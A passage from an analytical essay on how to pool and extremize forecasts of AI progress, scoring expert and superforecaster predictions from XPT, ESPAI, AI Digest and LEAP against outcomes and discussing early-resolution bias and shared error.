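Prieto also came close to testing extremizing directly, using 23 resolved yes-or-no questions about AI from an earlier Metaculus series. A mix of top Metaculus forecasters and AI safety experts had answered them. Prieto estimated how the log odds of their pooled forecasts related to the outcomes. The result implies a best extremizing factor of about 2, which means squaring the odds. Prieto calls this "very weak evidence of underconfidence".

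The 2016 ESPAI milestones favor the opposite adjustment. Perhaps practiced forecasters make cautious forecasts that benefit from extremizing, whereas researchers answering a survey make noisier ones. This would fit the results from the IARPA tournament. But the two sets contain only 23 and 32 questions, so the difference could be due to chance.

### The tournament's AI questions

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports how well the two groups forecast four measures of AI progress. Three were the benchmarks MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth was when AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), which it did in July 2025.

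Experts gave the results on the three benchmarks probabilities of 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%, while superforecasters gave them 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1%. For the IMO result, the figures were 8.6% and 2.3%. Since any exact score is very unlikely, these percentages make sense only as the probability of a result at least as good as the actual one. Here is what squaring the odds from a baseline of 50% does to them, compared with doubling their distance from a baseline of 10%:

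| Result | Experts | From 50% | From 10% | Superforecasters | From 50% | From 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 7% | 40% | 9.3% | 1.0% | 8.6% |
| MMLU | 25% | 10% | 50% | 7.2% | 0.6% | 5.1% |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 37% | 84% | 20.1% | 6% | 36% |
| IMO gold | 8.6% | 0.9% | 7.4% | 2.3% | 0.06% | 0.5% |

Extremizing away from a baseline of 50% makes every forecast worse. With a 10% baseline, it greatly improves the experts' benchmark forecasts but slightly worsens their IMO forecast, which was already below 10%. Nobody knew in 2022 which baseline would work better.

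These figures aren't a fair test of extremizing, because each threshold was set at the actual result. A model that scored 70% has certainly scored at least 70%, so any adjustment that raises the probability will look good. A calibrated group would give such results a probability of 50% on average, with individual probabilities spread evenly between 0% and 100%.

A fairer test treats each forecast as a curve over all possible results and measures how much probability it put near the actual one. Extremizing away from 50% by squaring the odds along the whole curve moves probability from both tails towards the middle. If we treat the experts' published percentages as points on such curves, extremizing multiplies the probability near the actual result by 0.76 for MATH, 0.96 for MMLU and 1.9 for QuALITY. The product of these figures is 1.4, so extremizing would have made almost no difference to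 the experts' benchmark forecasts. For the superforecasters, the same product is about 0.03, because the actual scores were far into the tail that extremizing shrinks. The IMO result makes extremizing look worse for both groups.

The choice between ordinary averages matters much less. When the two groups are weighted equally, the pooled probability of the MATH result is 15.4% with the mean and 14.3% with the geometric mean of odds, both well below the experts' 21.4%.

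Experts did better than superforecasters on AI but worse on climate technology, where both groups expected too much progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Experts' forecast for carbon dioxide captured from the air by machines was nearly twice the superforecasters', and both were far too high. In these examples, experts expected more change than superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate only on AI.

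The Forecasting Research Institute found that the median of all participants' forecasts was more accurate than individual participants' forecasts by about one standard deviation. Pooling usually beats the typical individual whatever the cause of disagreement, so this gain does not show that the disagreement was mostly noise. The institute also compared the forecasts with two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend. Individual forecasters did not beat either rule, and the pooled forecasts did not beat the trend rule.

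The project's organizers had hoped to learn whose long-term risk estimates to trust by comparing participants' short-term accuracy. But the correlations between accuracy and the various risk estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The results are therefore no basis for giving more weight to either the concerned or the skeptical participants. The test was weak, though, because many of the 38 questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that changed slowly, which do little to separate good forecasters from bad ones.

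### Forecasts made in 2025

*AI Digest*, a website of AI explainers and demonstrations, ran a survey on what AI would achieve by the end of 2025. The 421 participants were mostly early in their careers, and half of them expected HLMI by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the outcomes:

| Measure | When surveyed | Median forecast | Outcome |
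|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

Shortly after the survey opened, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the starting scores to 24% on FrontierMath and 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified. Some participants therefore knew about a large part of the year's progress.

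This group's forecasts were almost exactly right on two of the five benchmarks and too high on another, so pools of forecasters don't always underestimate AI benchmark results. Participants who expected HLMI soon were about as accurate as those who expected it later.

Part of the revenue error came from the survey itself. Its $4.7 billion baseline included an August 2024 figure for OpenAI, but revenue had already reached about $6.4 billion by the end of 2024, according to Epoch AI. The median forecast of $16 billion was 3.4 times the survey's baseline. The same growth from $6.4 billion would have given about $22 billion, so the outdated figure accounts for up to 40% of the shortfall. Most of the rest came from revenue growing almost fivefold in a year, which few participants expected.

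The survey's three resolved yes-or-no questions were also about AI risk, specifically whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were in three areas. These are a fairer test of extremizing than the XPT benchmarks because the survey set the thresholds in advance. OpenAI raised all three ratings. The median probabilities had been 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

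Extremizing the forecasts by squaring their odds changes the probabilities to 69%, 78% and 16%, and worsens the Brier score from 0.258 to 0.286. This result depends on a single decision by OpenAI. If it had left the third rating unchanged, squaring the odds would have improved the score from 0.124 to 0.056.

LEAP's panelists were further off on FrontierMath. In 2025, the median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* expected the best model to score 75% by 2030, and only 23% of experts expected 90% or more. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that models reached 94% by September 2026. Todd joined the panel in August 2025 and forecast 32% by the end of 2026, higher than most of the panel. Models had passed 32% by the end of 2025. The *AI Digest* participants had correctly forecast 40% for that date, so the choice of forecasters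 mattered more here than any reasonable choice of pooling rule.

Other LEAP forecasts were also too low. Most panelists expected AI to assist with about 4% of work by the end of 2025, and Todd puts the actual figure at 5.7%. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies reached $100 billion by July. In spring 2026, LEAP asked how long a software task AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The median expert forecast was 3.4 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that a model reached 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey closed.

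Forecasts of AI's wider economic effects have been more accurate so far. As Todd points out, most forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there has been none.

### A Millennium Prize problem, years early

The median LEAP expert gave AI a 60% chance of solving or substantially helping to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. In the 2024 ESPAI, according to Todd, the median researcher expected AI to solve such a problem in about 2054. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the prize problems, found with the company's model Claude. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that two organizations that develop proof-checking software endorsed the proof the next day.

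The 60% forecast looks reasonable given this outcome, and squaring its odds would improve it to 69%. But the same expert must have thought a solution was unlikely by the end of 2026. If the 60% were spread evenly over the years to 2040, the chance by the end of 2026 would be about 5%, and squaring the odds would cut it to 0.3%. Squaring the odds throughout a timeline therefore makes an early arrival look almost impossible, even as it makes the later forecasts more confident.

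How the question should resolve depends on what it means, and panelists already disagreed about that in 2025. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prize, called the proof historic but is withholding the money until mathematicians understand it, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic but withholds $1 million* (2026). Panelists who gave low forecasts because they expected the award process to be slow may therefore have been right about the process, even though they were asked about AI's contribution.

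### Why early results make forecasts look too low

Forecasts with distant deadlines can look too low just because an analyst checks them early. If an event is forecast to happen by 2030, the forecast can be proved right in 2026 but not proved wrong until the deadline. *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (Lehmann, 2025) shows that even a perfect forecaster appears to underestimate how often events happen if the analyst includes questions whose deadlines have not passed.

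Suppose someone correctly gives each of 100 independent milestones a 20% chance of happening within five years, and those that happen do so at a steady rate. After one year, four have happened and none of the others has resolved. Scoring only those four forecasts gives a poor Brier score of 0.64. After five years, 20 milestones have happened and 80 have not, and the score is 0.16, the best anyone could expect without knowing which milestones would happen.

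Lehmann analyzed 435,259 Metaculus forecasts on 2,018 events. Only 35 of the events had deadlines still in the future, but including them raised the rate at which forecast events seemed to happen by about 1.5 percentage points.

The XPT's question about the year in which AI would win IMO gold was among the 38 resolved questions because AI won early. Scoring questions that resolve this way overrepresents forecasts that underestimated AI progress. The Millennium Prize question has the same problem. LEAP's median FrontierMath forecast for 2030 was certainly too low, since the record score cannot fall, but any 2030 forecasts that were too high can't be identified until then. LEAP's forecasts for the end of 2025 are free of this bias, and those for the end of 2026 soon will be.

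Lehmann recommends excluding forecasts whose deadlines haven't passed or, better, asking for probabilities across time. ESPAI's HLMI curves give probabilities across time, so analysts can score the part of each curve that covers past years. But most respondents expect HLMI decades from now, so that part of the curve reveals very little.

### What shared error does to both models

Selection cannot explain all the errors, because forecasts of quantities on a fixed date resolve whether progress is fast or slow. Forecasters also made the same mistakes. Todd describes two such mistakes in his own forecasts. In early 2025, it was unclear whether the faster progress of the previous year would continue, so his forecasts often fell halfway between the faster and slower trends. He also hadn't fully appreciated that, when progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, rising from 2% to 4% on a benchmark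 is as large a step as rising from 10% to 20%. Other people who looked at the same charts could easily have made both mistakes.

The measurement-noise model assumes that the shared error s, measured in log odds, is zero. If it is not, averaging leaves all of s in the pooled forecast, as it does with a wording effect.

The information-diversity model excludes s by assuming that each forecaster is calibrated. People who consistently give benchmark results too little probability are not calibrated about benchmarks, even if they are calibrated about world events in general. If m is what the average log odds would have been without the shared error, extremizing from a baseline b gives

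b + a × (m + s − b) = b + a × (m − b) + a × s.

Extremizing multiplies the shared error by the same factor, a, as the evidence. Suppose a group's combined evidence supports a probability of 80%, but each person has only part of it and should say 67%. Squaring the odds restores 80%. If a shared error lowers everyone's forecast to 55%, squaring still helps a little, raising the pooled forecast to 60%. But if the error lowers everyone's forecast to 40%, squaring lowers the pooled forecast to 31%, further from 80%. The pooler sees only the 55% or 40% and cannot tell how much of it is due to error.

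Peker and Wilkening (2024) warn in *Robust Recalibration of Aggregate Probability Forecasts Using Meta-beliefs* that extremizing forecasts away from 50% often improves calibration but can backfire if forecasters share a biased prior. Their alternative uses forecasters' beliefs about other people's forecasts, as pivoting does.

Correcting a shared error requires knowing its direction. Benchmark forecasts have more often been too low than too high, but raising all forecasts would have worsened the *AI Digest* forecast for SWE-bench Verified and Metaculus forecasts of computing power. It is even less clear how to correct forecasts of an AI catastrophe, since the amount by which people underestimate a mathematics score is not evidence of how dangerous AI is.

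### How much a few related questions can show

The XPT's four AI results show how little a few related questions can establish. Experts gave them an average probability of 24.6%, where a calibrated group would average 50% in the long run. If the four results were independent, a calibrated group would have an average this low only about 4% of the time. But advances in language models drove all four, and if they were in effect one surprise, that chance rises to about 25%. For the superforecasters' average of 9.7%, the corresponding figures are 0.1% and 10%. The true chances probably lie between these extremes, so the evidence of a shared error is fairly strong for the superforecasters and much weaker for the experts.

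Other fields can supply more questions, but an extremizing factor estimated from politics or sport could be wrong for AI. *The knowability of the future* reports that prices on about a million resolved prediction-market contracts across twelve fields were well calibrated overall. However, *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026), a study of the markets Kalshi and Polymarket, finds that combining fields can hide large differences in calibration between them. For example, if 70% of the AI events that forecasters put at 50% happen, but only 30% of such climate events do, an equal mixture of the two looks perfectly calibrated.

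Few published studies compare pooling rules on AI questions. Most published scores are for the median or a website's own pooled forecast, so they don't show whether another rule would have done better on the same individual forecasts. Most of the available questions cover a few years at most, and they tend to be about things that are easy to measure, such as benchmark scores and revenue.

The XPT's next set of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Experts put the probability at 9% and superforecasters at 1%. The two groups' Brier scores on this question will differ by only 0.008 if he does not, and by 0.15 if he does, though in that case both groups will have been badly wrong.
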